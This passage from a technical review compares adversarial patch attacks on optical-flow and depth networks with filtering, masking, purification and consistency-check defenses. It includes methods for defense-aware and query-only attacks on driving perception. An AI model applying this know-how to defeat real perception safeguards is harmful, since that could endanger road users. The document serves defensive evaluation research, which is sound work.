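| I-FGSM, 0.01 | 58.56 | 22.64 | 57.46 |

The attack setting that worked best against the undefended network was the worst of these five against both filters. Another setting, with a different optimizer and a step size of 0.01, got past ILP almost unhindered. Anyone who had reused the first setting for a defense-aware attack would have reported a drop from 76 pixels to about 3 and concluded that both LGS and ILP withstand an informed attacker.

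### The exception of FlowNetC

Scheurer and colleagues tested three older networks (FlowNetC, SpyNet and PWC-Net), three more accurate recent ones (RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer), and FlowNetCRobust, a version of FlowNetC from Schrodi and colleagues that uses a wider area around each point. They optimized patches 100 pixels wide on KITTI Raw, the unlabeled street recordings, varying the patches' position randomly and their rotation and size slightly. They then tested the patches on the 200 KITTI 2015 frame pairs for which the true flow is known. For each network and filter, they trained four patches per setting and reported the average for the setting that did the most damage.

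Their robustness score, where lower is better, is the EPE between the flow on the clean frames and the flow on the attacked frames, with the filter applied to both and the patch area excluded.

| Network | No filter, vanilla | LGS, vanilla | LGS, LGS-aware | ILP, vanilla | ILP, ILP-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
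| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

On FlowNetC, the filters work very well against an attacker who doesn't know about them, as Anand and colleagues had seen in action recognition. But ILP is close to useless against an attacker who does. The ILP-aware patch shifted FlowNetC's flow by 56.56 pixels without the filter and by 55.26 with it. LGS did better, reducing the effect of the LGS-aware patch from 50.46 to 23.36 pixels. That patch was also weaker before filtering than a vanilla patch, which shifted the flow by 73.74 pixels, because smoothness limits a patch's effect.

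An attack can still work when the attacker guesses the wrong filter. Patches made for LGS shifted FlowNetC's flow by 23.04 pixels when ILP was the defense, and patches made for ILP shifted it by 10.99 pixels when LGS was the defense. Smooth patches are harder for either filter to detect.

An engineer who is free to change the network would gain more from replacing FlowNetC with FlowNetCRobust than from adding either filter. With no filter, FlowNetCRobust scores 1.78 under the vanilla attack, less than half of FlowNetC's score with LGS, and its average error on clean frames is 11.10 pixels, compared with 15.42 for FlowNetC. If the network can't be changed, the engineer could use LGS to stop old patches copied from the internet.

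For the other six networks, every filtered score in the table is worse than the unfiltered one, even for vanilla patches. RAFT's score more than quadruples. Taken at face value, the filters make patches more effective, which is strange because they blacken or repaint the patch. RAFT's scores with LGS are also suspiciously similar, at 1.45 for vanilla patches, 1.46 for LGS-aware ones and 1.47 for ILP-aware ones, since patches produced in three different ways should not fool a network to the same degree.

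### A checkerboard works just as well

The explanation is visible in the patches. Those that Scheurer and colleagues optimized against filtered FlowNetC were smooth, as the penalty was meant to make them. The most effective patches against filtered RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were full of harsh noise, which is what LGS and ILP detect. For GMA and FlowFormer, the most effective setting was I-FGSM with a step of 1, after which the software clipped every color value to the range from 0 to 1. A step that large pushes every value to 0 or 1, so the patch can hardly be smooth.

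Scheurer and colleagues suspected that these patches were affecting the filter, not the network. To test this, they replaced the optimized patch with an unoptimized plain checkerboard, which has very large first and second derivatives. The table gives the same robustness score as before.

| Network | No filter | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 1.19 | 3.69 | 3.84 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 0.51 | 3.26 | 3.35 |
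| RAFT | 0.19 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| GMA | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| FlowFormer | 0.44 | 1.61 | 1.86 |

The checkerboard barely affects any of these networks without a filter, but with one it scores about as high as the optimized patches did on every network except FlowNetC.

The reason is that the filters damage clean frames. Both LGS and ILP rescale their measure of sharpness by the sharpest spot in the frame. For example, if a hedge's blocks average 0.2 in a clean frame, they are above the threshold of 0.15, so LGS blackens the hedge. Adding a checkerboard whose edges are twice as sharp as anything else in the frame lowers the hedge's average to 0.1, so LGS blackens only the checkerboard. The hedge is now visible in RAFT's input, so the flow estimate there changes a great deal and becomes more accurate.

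The robustness score counts a change in the output as damage even when the attack makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose the true flow at a point on a car is 10 pixels. On the clean frame, the filter removes the car's texture and RAFT estimates 6. With the patch in view, the texture survives and RAFT estimates 10. The score records 4 pixels of damage, although the estimate is now correct. Scheurer and colleagues show such a case from KITTI, in which RAFT with the LGS filter gets a car's flow badly wrong on the clean frame and mostly right on the attacked one.

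On FlowNetC with LGS, the vanilla patch scored 3.75 and the checkerboard scored 3.69, so nearly all of the vanilla patch's score is probably the filter's usual side effect. This suggests that LGS had neutralized the patch almost completely.

### Errors against the true flow

The EPE against the true flow can show whether a filter helps, which a score that counts corrections as damage cannot. The appendix by Scheurer and colleagues reports this EPE with and without an attack. In the next table, the attacked columns give results for the network without a filter under vanilla patches, and for each filter under patches optimized against it.

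| Network | Clean, no filter | Clean, LGS | Clean, ILP | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, LGS | Attacked, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 | 84.48 | 34.41 | 65.02 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 | 12.64 | 11.68 | 12.31 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 | 15.27 | 15.43 | 15.65 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 | 25.11 | 25.28 | 25.29 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
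| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On clean frames, both filters make every network worse, and they hurt the accurate ones most. RAFT's error more than doubles, while SpyNet's, already 24 pixels without a filter, rises by less than 5%. The main argument against using the filters is that RAFT is more accurate with a patch in view and no filter (an error of 0.80 pixels) than with a filter and no patch (1.36 pixels with ILP and 1.42 with LGS).

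But the claim by Scheurer and colleagues that the filters harm robustness on every network except FlowNetC holds only for their own score. Measured against the true flow, attacked RAFT has a lower error with ILP (0.68) than without it (0.80). When a patch is in view, ILP brings five of the seven networks closer to the true flow, including GMA, FlowFormer and FlowNetCRobust. Filtered networks also came close to their normal accuracy with the checkerboard, and Scheurer and colleagues note that the filters could be effective if they did not alter clean frames.

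The filter's benefit depends on how often a patch is in view. For RAFT, ILP adds 0.73 pixels of error on each clean frame and removes 0.12 on each attacked one, so it lowers the average error only if more than about 86% of all frames contain a patch. For FlowNetC, LGS adds 1.28 pixels and removes about 50, so it lowers the average once 2.5% of frames contain one. These figures treat an error on a pedestrian like an error on a wall, which a real system would not do, but no sensible weighting would make 86% a realistic share of frames on a real road.

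The 0.68 for attacked RAFT may also be too flattering. Scheurer and colleagues measured a patch's strength by how far it moved the flow from the network's clean output. For bare RAFT, that is nearly the same as error against the true flow, because its clean output is off by only 0.63 pixels. Filtered RAFT is off by 1.36 before any attack, so a patch can score well by moving the output back toward the true flow, and the search for the strongest attack favored such patches. An attacker who wants a collision would instead pick the patches that cause the largest error against the true flow. Those patches could well do more damage to filtered RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer than the reported figures show.

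A filter can't help these networks much anyway. The vanilla attack raises RAFT's error by only 0.17 pixels. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer mostly recognize the patch as an object that stays in the same place in both frames, so they estimate zero motion for it and estimate the motion around it correctly.

The checkerboard result suggests a possible repair, which is to divide by a fixed constant instead of the frame's own maximum. If a sharp object in view keeps the filter from altering the hedges, this should have a similar effect on clean frames, but it would also give the attacker a fixed limit to stay under. Scheurer and colleagues tested neither this change nor a filter that runs only after a separate detector has found a patch.

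### Street scenes and rendered films

The KITTI results hold for some kinds of image but not all. Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiments on four more datasets, with new patches for each. On HD1K, a set of real street recordings, and Spring, a recent and highly detailed rendered dataset, the filters again made most networks less accurate and less robust. RAFT's clean error on Spring rose from 0.29 to 0.66 pixels with LGS and to 0.40 with ILP.

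On Sintel, the older animated film, the filters worked roughly as intended. Neither filter raised any network's clean error by more than 0.09 pixels on the film's final rendering. Six of the seven networks, all except SpyNet, had a better robustness score with either filter than without one, even counting only the most damaging of the three kinds of patch. Among the accurate networks, GMA gained the most, with its score falling from 4.72 without a filter to at most 0.24 with ILP.

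That is the best result for a filter anywhere in the study, but the attack may not have suited Sintel. The search on KITTI favored noisy patches for filtered GMA because they exploited the damage to clean frames, and there is little such damage on Sintel. If Scheurer and colleagues reused the KITTI settings, ILP was tested against the kind of patch it detects best, and a smoother one might have evaded it.

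The difference between the datasets comes from ordinary scene texture. Scheurer and colleagues counted how often color changes of each size occur. In Sintel and Driving, another older rendered dataset, changes become rarer at an even rate as they get steeper. KITTI, HD1K and Spring don't show such a clean decline. A threshold on sharpness can separate a patch from the smooth surfaces of an old animated film, but on a real street it also catches leaves, fences and paint. Results on Driving were mixed and don't mean much, since RAFT was off by around 40 pixels there on clean frames.

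### LGS in front of depth networks

Scheurer and colleagues tested only optical flow. In *BadPart*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested LGS on four depth networks and three flow networks. They used the settings recommended for classifiers, so the smoothing was much gentler than in the flow experiments above. They measured how much of each clean image LGS altered and the resulting percentage change in the output.

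| Network | Task | Image area altered | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | depth | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| DepthHints | depth | 25.9% | 17.0% |
| PlaneDepth | depth | 31.8% | 15.7% |
| SQLDepth | depth | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| FlowNetC | flow | 19.0% | 29.7% |
| FlowNet2 | flow | 19.7% | 27.5% |
| PWC-Net | flow | 16.9% | 38.3% |

An error of 17% would put a van at 15 m about 2.5 m too near or too far, even without an attack. The flow networks suffered more even with less filtering, perhaps because a depth network can often infer the distance to a blackened section of hedge from its surroundings, while a flow network has to find that section again in the next frame. Cheng and colleagues concluded from these numbers that LGS is impractical for both tasks. They did not optimize any patch against LGS, so it remains unknown how well it would protect a depth network from a defense-aware attack.

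Their own attack is still relevant because it needs no derivatives. It repeatedly picks a small square inside the patch, adds 20 random noise patterns to it, and measures how much each one increases the error of the network's output. It then estimates the gradient from a weighted average of the patterns. With a patch covering 2% of the image, the attack shifted Monodepth2's depth estimate over the patch by an average of 89.75 m, compared with 90.99 m for an attacker with full access to the network. On the flow networks, its effect was much smaller than that of the full-access attack, at 5.26 pixels compared with 149.30 on PWC-Net.

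An attacker could apply the same procedure to a network and its filter together, without working out stand-ins for any step. The noise starts at 10% of the brightness range, large enough to push some pixels across a threshold where an exact derivative would be zero. The attack needs access to the output and a very large number of queries, up to a million in these experiments. That is unrealistic for a stranger's moving car but easy for an online service or a car the attacker owns. Cheng and colleagues attacked a Google service for portrait photos with 50,000 queries in less than four hours, and its depth estimate for the patched area fell by 43.5%. In separate tests on Monodepth2 and FlowNet2, Blacklight, a defense that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected none of their queries.

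### Advice for testing the next filter

Based on their experience, Scheurer and colleagues advise that anyone proposing a defense for a network with an output at every pixel should report its robustness under a strong attack on the defended system, as well as the clean error and results for the flow itself. They add that methods for breaking classifier defenses need individual tuning before they work on flow. In their own search, the optimizer that broke FlowNetC with the filters was different from the one that broke it without them.

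Their appendix also suggests reporting the error against the true flow under attack alongside the robustness score, and having the attacker maximize that error. Otherwise, the test may reward patches that repair damage caused by the defense.

The study is also limited to two filters, both of which look for steep color changes. Scheurer and colleagues expect their findings to apply to future filters of that kind, but they leave open whether more specialized methods could protect optical flow. Another limit is that they pasted the patches into the images digitally, always at about the same size.

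*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers a wider range of patch defenses, comparing 11 of them under 13 patch attacks on 11 object detectors. Defense-aware attacks got past many of these defenses too, though defenses with complex or randomized models held up relatively well. It is uncertain whether the same would be true for flow networks. For flow, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* evaluates a newer defense that also leaves the network unchanged, but the attack it uses perturbs the whole first frame. The defense averages out faint noise, so it may do nothing about a patch.

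## Does masking or smoothing the whole image protect a depth network?

LGS and ILP work by locating a patch, but an attack that slightly changes every pixel has no patch to locate. A defense against such an attack has to treat the whole frame, either by hiding most of the pixels from the depth network or by compressing, blurring or redrawing the image to remove the perturbation's effect. Researchers have tested masking against whole-image perturbations, but compression and blurring mainly against patches. Masking gave good protection until the attacker took it into account. Compression and added noise left large errors in most tests. Blurring weakened the patches but also made depth estimates on clean images worse.

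### Masking the pixels that depth estimation does not need

A depth network can estimate depth fairly accurately from a small share of an image's pixels. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (Hu and Okatani, 2019) turned this earlier finding into a defense. The useful pixels resemble the cues people use to judge depth, and faint perturbations don't fool people. Hu and Okatani therefore suspected that the attacks work mostly through the other pixels. If so, blacking those out should remove most of the damage.

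A second network, $G$, chooses the pixels to keep. It takes the image $x$ and outputs a mask $G(x)$ with a weight for every pixel. The defense multiplies the image by the mask and passes the result to the depth network $N$. To train $G$, one minimizes

$$\ell\big(y,\; N(x \otimes G(x))\big) + \lambda \frac{1}{n} \lVert G(x) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the depth map that $N$ should produce, $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $n$ is the number of pixels. The first term is the depth error. It compares the depths themselves, their changes from pixel to pixel, and the directions in which surfaces face. The second term is the average weight in the mask, so it charges for every pixel kept. With $\lambda = 1$, keeping another 10% of the pixels at full weight costs 0.1 and pays off only if it lowers the depth error term by more than that. Training changes $G$ and leaves $N$ as it was.

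Hu and Okatani tested the idea on 654 images from NYU-v2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth. Their attack changes every pixel's value by up to epsilon in a single step, in the direction that increases the depth error. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

| Input to the depth network | No attack | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.555 | 1.055 | 1.139 |
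| Attacked image, mask from the clean image | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Attacked image, mask from the attacked image | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.943 |
| As above, with the attack optimized through the mask | 0.683 | 1.052 | 1.108 |

With a mask computed from the clean image, an attack at epsilon 0.05 raises the error by only 0.013 m. This shows that a good mask can stop the attack, but no real system could use this one, because it would have only the attacked image. A mask computed from the attacked image works less well, because the perturbation, though made to fool $N$, also makes $G$ select worse pixels.

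When the attacker optimizes against both networks together, the error is 1.052 m, almost the same as with no mask. The mask also raises the error on clean images by 23%.

Hu and Okatani conclude from the clean-image mask that attacks work mostly by changing pixels that depth estimation does not need. The experiment does not establish this, because they optimized the perturbation for the complete image. A pattern spread over the whole image may fail once most of the image is black, even if its strongest parts were in pixels the mask keeps. A direct test would let the attacker change only those pixels. Their visualizations show perturbations that look random and have no visible relation to the mask. Hu and Okatani suggest this is because the attack limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change.

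### A mask network trained on attacks

The obvious fix is to train $G$ to choose the right pixels from an attacked image. Hu and Okatani did this by adversarial training, which means including attacked images in the training data. They attacked about half of the training images, with epsilon drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.3 and up to 10 steps per attack. They trained $G$ so that $N$ would still output the true depth from the masked image. They did not retrain $N$, so an engineer could add the trained $G$ to an existing depth network.

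The next table gives the RMSE under a 10-step attack, which is much stronger than the single-step attack used above. For comparison, Hu and Okatani also trained a version of the depth network itself on attacked images.

| Defense | No attack | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 1.465 | 1.792 | 2.107 |
| Depth network trained on attacks | 0.682 | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.798 |
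| Ordinary mask from the clean image | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.743 |
| Hardened mask from the attacked image | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.703 |

The hardened mask has the lowest error of the three defenses in every column, and it adds only 0.06 m of error on clean images. Some of its advantage over the ordinary mask may not come from adversarial training. Hu and Okatani set $\lambda$ to 1 for the hardened mask and 5 for the ordinary one, so the hardened mask could keep more of the image for the same penalty.

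However, every attack in this table targets only the original depth network, which makes the test easy for a defense to pass. In the second row, the depth network trained on attacks is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at epsilon 0.05, which would be very odd if the attack had been aimed at it. The test shows only that perturbations made for the original network don't carry over to this one. The same caution applies to the hardened mask.

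Hu and Okatani never tested the hardened mask against an attacker with full knowledge. In further experiments, they made attacks that maximized five measures of depth error, and the error with the hardened mask stayed between 0.659 and 0.666 m, compared with about 1.7 to 1.8 m without it. They also tried larger mask networks, which helped slightly. The attacker had no knowledge of the mask in either experiment. After the result of 1.052 m, they chose to consider only attackers who assume that $N$ works alone, and their conclusion claims protection only on that condition.

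Such an attack would be easier to run than the attacks on LGS and ILP because it needs no stand-in derivatives. The mask network is an ordinary neural network, so standard software can compute gradients through it and the depth network in one pass. Adversarial training may still have made $G$ harder to fool, but that training used perturbations aimed at $N$, and an informed attacker would target both $G$ and $N$.

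The results also don't show whether masking protects against patches, because Hu and Okatani tested only whole-image perturbations. If someone sticks a patch on the back of a van, the mask might keep it because it has strong edges, and the attack would pass through intact. The mask might instead remove the patch, leaving the network to estimate the van's distance from whatever remains of its outline. Either could happen with a network that has been exposed only to faint perturbations.

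### Compression, blur and noise against patches

Simpler transformations need no mask network. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Reducing the color depth rounds each color channel to fewer levels, such as 32 with five bits or four with two. Median blur is the same as the median filter. Added random noise is meant to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, tends to lose detail that it did not see in training.

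In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), Cheng, Liang and colleagues tried all five on KITTI street scenes. Their patch covered a ninth of the rear of a vehicle 7 m ahead. With no defense, it caused an average depth error over the vehicle of 16.84 m on Monodepth2, 15.23 m on DepthHints and 6.31 m on Manydepth. They then varied the strength of each transformation, using JPEG qualities from 90 down to 20, color depths from five bits to two, median windows from 5 to 25 pixels, noise with a standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1, and four autoencoders trained on KITTI images.

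The patch still caused errors of more than 5 m with every method except the median blur. The blur weakened the attack, but it also made depth estimates for the unpatched vehicle much worse.

*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with a stronger attack. The attack optimized the patch's shape and position as well as its colors, and caused an average depth error of about 19 m on Monodepth2. In most cases the error stayed above 10 m after JPEG compression, color reduction or added noise. Median blur again removed much of the attack's effect and distorted the depth of the clean vehicle.

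*APARATE* and *SAAM* (both Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) give figures for individual settings. An APARATE patch goes on a car or a pedestrian and is meant to alter the estimated depth of the whole object. A SAAM patch looks like a picture on a wall and targets indoor scenes. The table lists the average error over the whole object for APARATE and over only the patch area for SAAM. For APARATE, the error is the change in disparity, on a scale from 0 (the farthest point in the image) to 1 (the nearest). The column for images without a patch shows the error that the filter itself causes.

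| Filter | APARATE patch | No patch | SAAM patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Median blur, 5 pixels | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Median blur, 20 pixels | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.089 | 0.20 |

Guesmi and colleagues conclude that the APARATE patch remains effective, with a typical error of 0.2, which they equate with more than 5 m. But their figures suggest that JPEG compression works better than this conclusion implies. At quality 30, it removes nearly three quarters of the error and adds almost none on clean images.

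There are reasons to distrust this, though. Noise of 0.01 is barely visible, yet the error with it is less than half the unfiltered error. Guesmi and colleagues had trained both patches under random noise of up to 0.1, so noise this faint should hardly matter. JPEG at quality 90, which also changes the image little, gives errors of 0.23 and 0.25. The filtered tests probably used different scenes or patch sizes from the unfiltered ones, in which case the first row is not a fair baseline. Within the JPEG results, increasing compression from quality 90 to 30 lowers the error by about a third for both patches.

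The clean error of 0.001 is also hard to reconcile with *BadDepth* (2025), which found that compressing images to 60% quality significantly harmed normal depth estimation and left a backdoor working. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a depth network's training so that it fails when a chosen object comes into view. This differs from optimizing a patch against a finished network, but the harm to depth estimation on clean images does not depend on the attack.

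All the depth studies that report clean errors agree on median blur. With a 5-pixel window, the error is 0.13 with an APARATE patch and 0.09 without one, so much of the remaining error may come from the blur itself. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) lists Gaussian blur among the attacks it uses on Monodepth2. The same study retrains the network instead. Whole-image perturbations with an epsilon of 0.1 caused errors of more than 10 m on the original Monodepth2 and less than 1 m on the retrained versions.

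The filters also damage thin objects, which explains part of the harm they do. At a focal length of 700 pixels, a signpost 10 cm wide and 20 m away is 3.5 pixels wide in the image. It fills only about a third of a median window 10 pixels wide, so the median is a background value and the post vanishes. A 12-pixel-wide stripe in an adversarial patch survives the same filter.

### Why a printable patch survives mild smoothing

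An attacker who wants to print a patch cannot know how far away the camera will be or how the light will fall. The usual answer is to optimize the average effect over many random changes:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[ L\big(N(I \oplus t(P))\big) \right],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation of the patch $P$, $I \oplus t(P)$ is the image with the transformed patch in it, and $L$ is the depth error. Mathew and colleagues rotated and rescaled their patches in this way, and Yamanaka and colleagues added changes of perspective. The SAAM patches also went through changes of brightness and contrast, noise and cropping. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, with vehicles between 7 and 35 m away, such training increased the depth error by about 41%.

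Rescaling a patch also smooths it. A SAAM patch is 256 pixels wide, but if it fills 1% of a 640 × 480 image, it appears only about 55 pixels wide. Each pixel that reaches the depth network then averages roughly 20 pixels of the original pattern. This removes finer detail before any defense is applied, so the optimization has to rely on larger shapes, which mild JPEG compression or a small blur also leaves in place.

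Many printable patches are smooth on purpose as well. According to Guesmi and colleagues, a camera may not capture extreme differences between neighboring pixels. Their attacks therefore include a penalty on such differences,

$$\sum_{k} \sqrt{(\Delta_a P_k)^2 + (\Delta_b P_k)^2},$$

where $\Delta_a P_k$ and $\Delta_b P_k$ are the differences between pixel $k$ of the patch and the next pixel across and down. Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use similar penalties. Scheurer and colleagues added nearly the same penalty to get optical-flow patches past LGS. An attacker who only wants a patch that prints well may therefore weaken the filters in this way without having heard of them.

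In a road test by Cheng and colleagues, a patch still caused large depth errors after its pattern had passed through a printer, a lens, an image sensor and a phone's video compression. They stuck the printed patch on the back of a BMW and filmed it with the phone from a car 7 to 10 m behind. Over three routes with different light and turns, the average depth error was 7.77 m, compared with 0.64 m on the same routes without the patch. But Zhao and colleagues report that glaring light, rain and snow make their patches much less effective, because the camera no longer records the pattern fully.

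This explanation of why patches survive is plausible but untested. None of these depth studies applied the same filter to patches trained with and without the random changes, a comparison that would show how much of the resistance comes from the training.

### Attackers who include the filter

Cheng, Guesmi and Zhao and their colleagues all describe applying the transformations to finished patches, and none describes optimizing a patch through JPEG compression, a blur or an autoencoder. Added noise is a partial exception, because Guesmi and colleagues had used it when training their patch, though for another reason. Most of these results therefore come from attacks that weren't designed to survive the defense, and median blur could help less against an attack that was.

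In robotics, *DRIFT* (2026) measured how much protection a filter loses when the attacker accounts for it. The attack uses a patch in the camera's view to target networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker included the compression in the optimization. That is still far below the rate without compression, so JPEG still gave some protection. These figures may not carry over to depth networks, but they suggest that testing a filter only against attacks that ignore it can overstate its protection.

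Like the attack in *BadPart*, the projector attack by Kusakabe and colleagues needs no gradients. A projector cast patterns of light onto a model locker, a camera photographed each result for the depth network, and software chose the next patterns using only the depth maps. One search ran for 800 rounds of 31 patterns, or 24,800 projections. A pattern optimized in a computer simulation lost much of its effect in the real scene, but the pattern optimized with the real equipment made part of the locker disappear from the depth map. The method also worked on Depth Anything v2, a more recent depth network.

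Kusakabe and colleagues tested no defense, but the same search could run with a JPEG or median filter between the camera and the network, because it scores each pattern using only the final depth map.

### Redrawing the image

Diffusion-based purification goes further than smoothing. It adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to remove the noise step by step. This should produce a clean-looking version of the same picture.

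Purification has worked well as a defense for image classifiers, partly because it is hard to attack. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier attacks failed because gradients vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the purified output is random. *DiffAttack* overcomes these problems and breaks the purified classifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examines how researchers had tested such defenses and recommends a more reliable method. *NAPPure* (2025), a later purification method also for image classifiers, addresses perturbations that are not simply added to the pixels.

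These results give little reason to expect good protection for depth. A classifier can still work if the redrawn van is recognizable as a van, but a depth network also needs the van's size and position on the road to stay the same. Patches are also harder to hide with noise than small perturbations are. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would easily hide a perturbation of 8/255 (about 0.03), but the contrast inside a patch can span the full range from 0 to 1, and noise strong enough to hide that would also hide much of the street. Cheng and colleagues tested autoencoders, which redraw the image in a simpler way, and the patched vehicle was still more than 5 m out of place.

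## Do an attacked depth map and other outputs from the same image contradict each other?

Darkening, blurring and redrawing change the depth network's input image, so they reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. A consistency check leaves the image unchanged and compares the depth map with other outputs computed from the same image, raising an alarm if they disagree too much. Many driving systems already compute a suitable second output, semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or building. If an attack erases a van from the depth map but not from the segmentation, the two outputs conflict. Such checks have caught most strong whole-image perturbations. There is much less evidence on patches, and an attacker can try to make both outputs wrong in the same way.

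### Comparing outlines

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a detector for a network that outputs both depth and segmentation. The two tasks share an encoder, the layers that turn the image into features, and each has its own decoder. The detector compares the edges in the image, the depth map and the segmentation, which should fall on the same pixels. For example, where a van stands in front of a house, the brightness usually changes at the van's edge, the depth jumps, and the class switches from vehicle to building.

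The detector first computes an edge map from each source. For the image, it takes the difference between neighboring pixels, averaged over the three color channels. For the segmentation, it sets the edge value to 1 where two neighboring pixels belong to different classes and 0 elsewhere. For depth, it takes the inverse $1/d$ at each pixel, divides it by its average over the image, and takes the differences between neighbors. Nearby objects therefore get stronger edges. For example, a step from 15 m to 60 m changes $1/d$ by 0.05, while an equal step from 50 m to 95 m changes it by only about 0.009.

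The detector then compares the maps in pairs: image with segmentation, image with depth, and segmentation with depth. It uses structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures are. In a small window of two edge maps $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. The average over all windows is the score for the pair.

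Scores are far below 1 even without an attack, because shadows and lane markings have edges in the image but none in the depth map. On clean KITTI images, the average score was 0.21 for image and segmentation, 0.36 for image and depth, and 0.44 for segmentation and depth. Klingner and colleagues therefore use clean-image scores to set a separate threshold for each pair. They flag an image as attacked if at least two of the three pairs score below their thresholds.

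They chose the thresholds so that 5% of clean images trigger the alarm. If the three comparisons failed independently, each could fail on about 13.5% of clean images, since $3(0.135)^2 - 2(0.135)^3 \approx 0.05$. But every edge map appears in two of the comparisons, so failures tend to occur together, and each comparison's failure rate has to be lower than that.

The method tests where depth changes, and only weakly how large the depth is. If an attack made everything in the scene look four times as far away, dividing by the average would cancel the factor and the depth edges would not change. If an attack changed only the van's depth, from 15 m to 30 m with the house still at 60 m, the van's outline would become fainter but stay in the same place. An attack that kept outlines intact but changed the distances inside them, which the brakes depend on, would be hard to detect this way.

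### Training for agreement

Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make its outlines agree better on clean images, so that an attack would cause a larger drop. They added a third term to the two ordinary training losses:

$$J = J_{\text{seg}} + J_{\text{depth}} + \mu J_{\text{con}}, \qquad J_{\text{con}} = 1 - \overline{\text{SSIM}},$$

where the bar is an average over all pixels, the three pairs, and the horizontal and vertical edges. Training needs derivatives, and the final class of a pixel has none, so this loss uses edges in the class probabilities instead.

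The weight $\mu$ was only 0.003, and agreement rose by just 0.01 between image and segmentation, 0.02 between image and depth, and 0.03 between segmentation and depth. Training only for agreement between image and depth raised that score from 0.34 to 0.52 but lowered the score for segmentation and depth from 0.41 to 0.24, presumably because the depth map picked up texture from the image.

Even the small gain helped detection. Against a single-step attack of strength 8 on KITTI, the detection rate was 97% with the extra loss and 70% without it. Accuracy did not suffer, and depth RMSE fell slightly, from 6.22 to 6.14 m. But the loss requires retraining, so an engineer who has to leave the network unchanged should expect the lower detection rate.

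### Detection by attack and strength

The next table gives the percentage of altered images that triggered the alarm, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. The strength is the root-mean-square change per pixel, apparently in units of 1/255. FGSM is a single-step attack like the one Hu and Okatani used against masking. BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. Orthogonal-PGD is designed to get past detectors.

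| Alteration | KITTI, 2 | KITTI, 4 | KITTI, 8 | KITTI, 16 | Cityscapes, 2 | Cityscapes, 4 | Cityscapes, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| BIM | 7 | 28 | 74 | 98 | 38 | 86 | 99 |
| PGD | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 37 | 89 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 49 | 99 | 100 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 4 | 11 | 65 |

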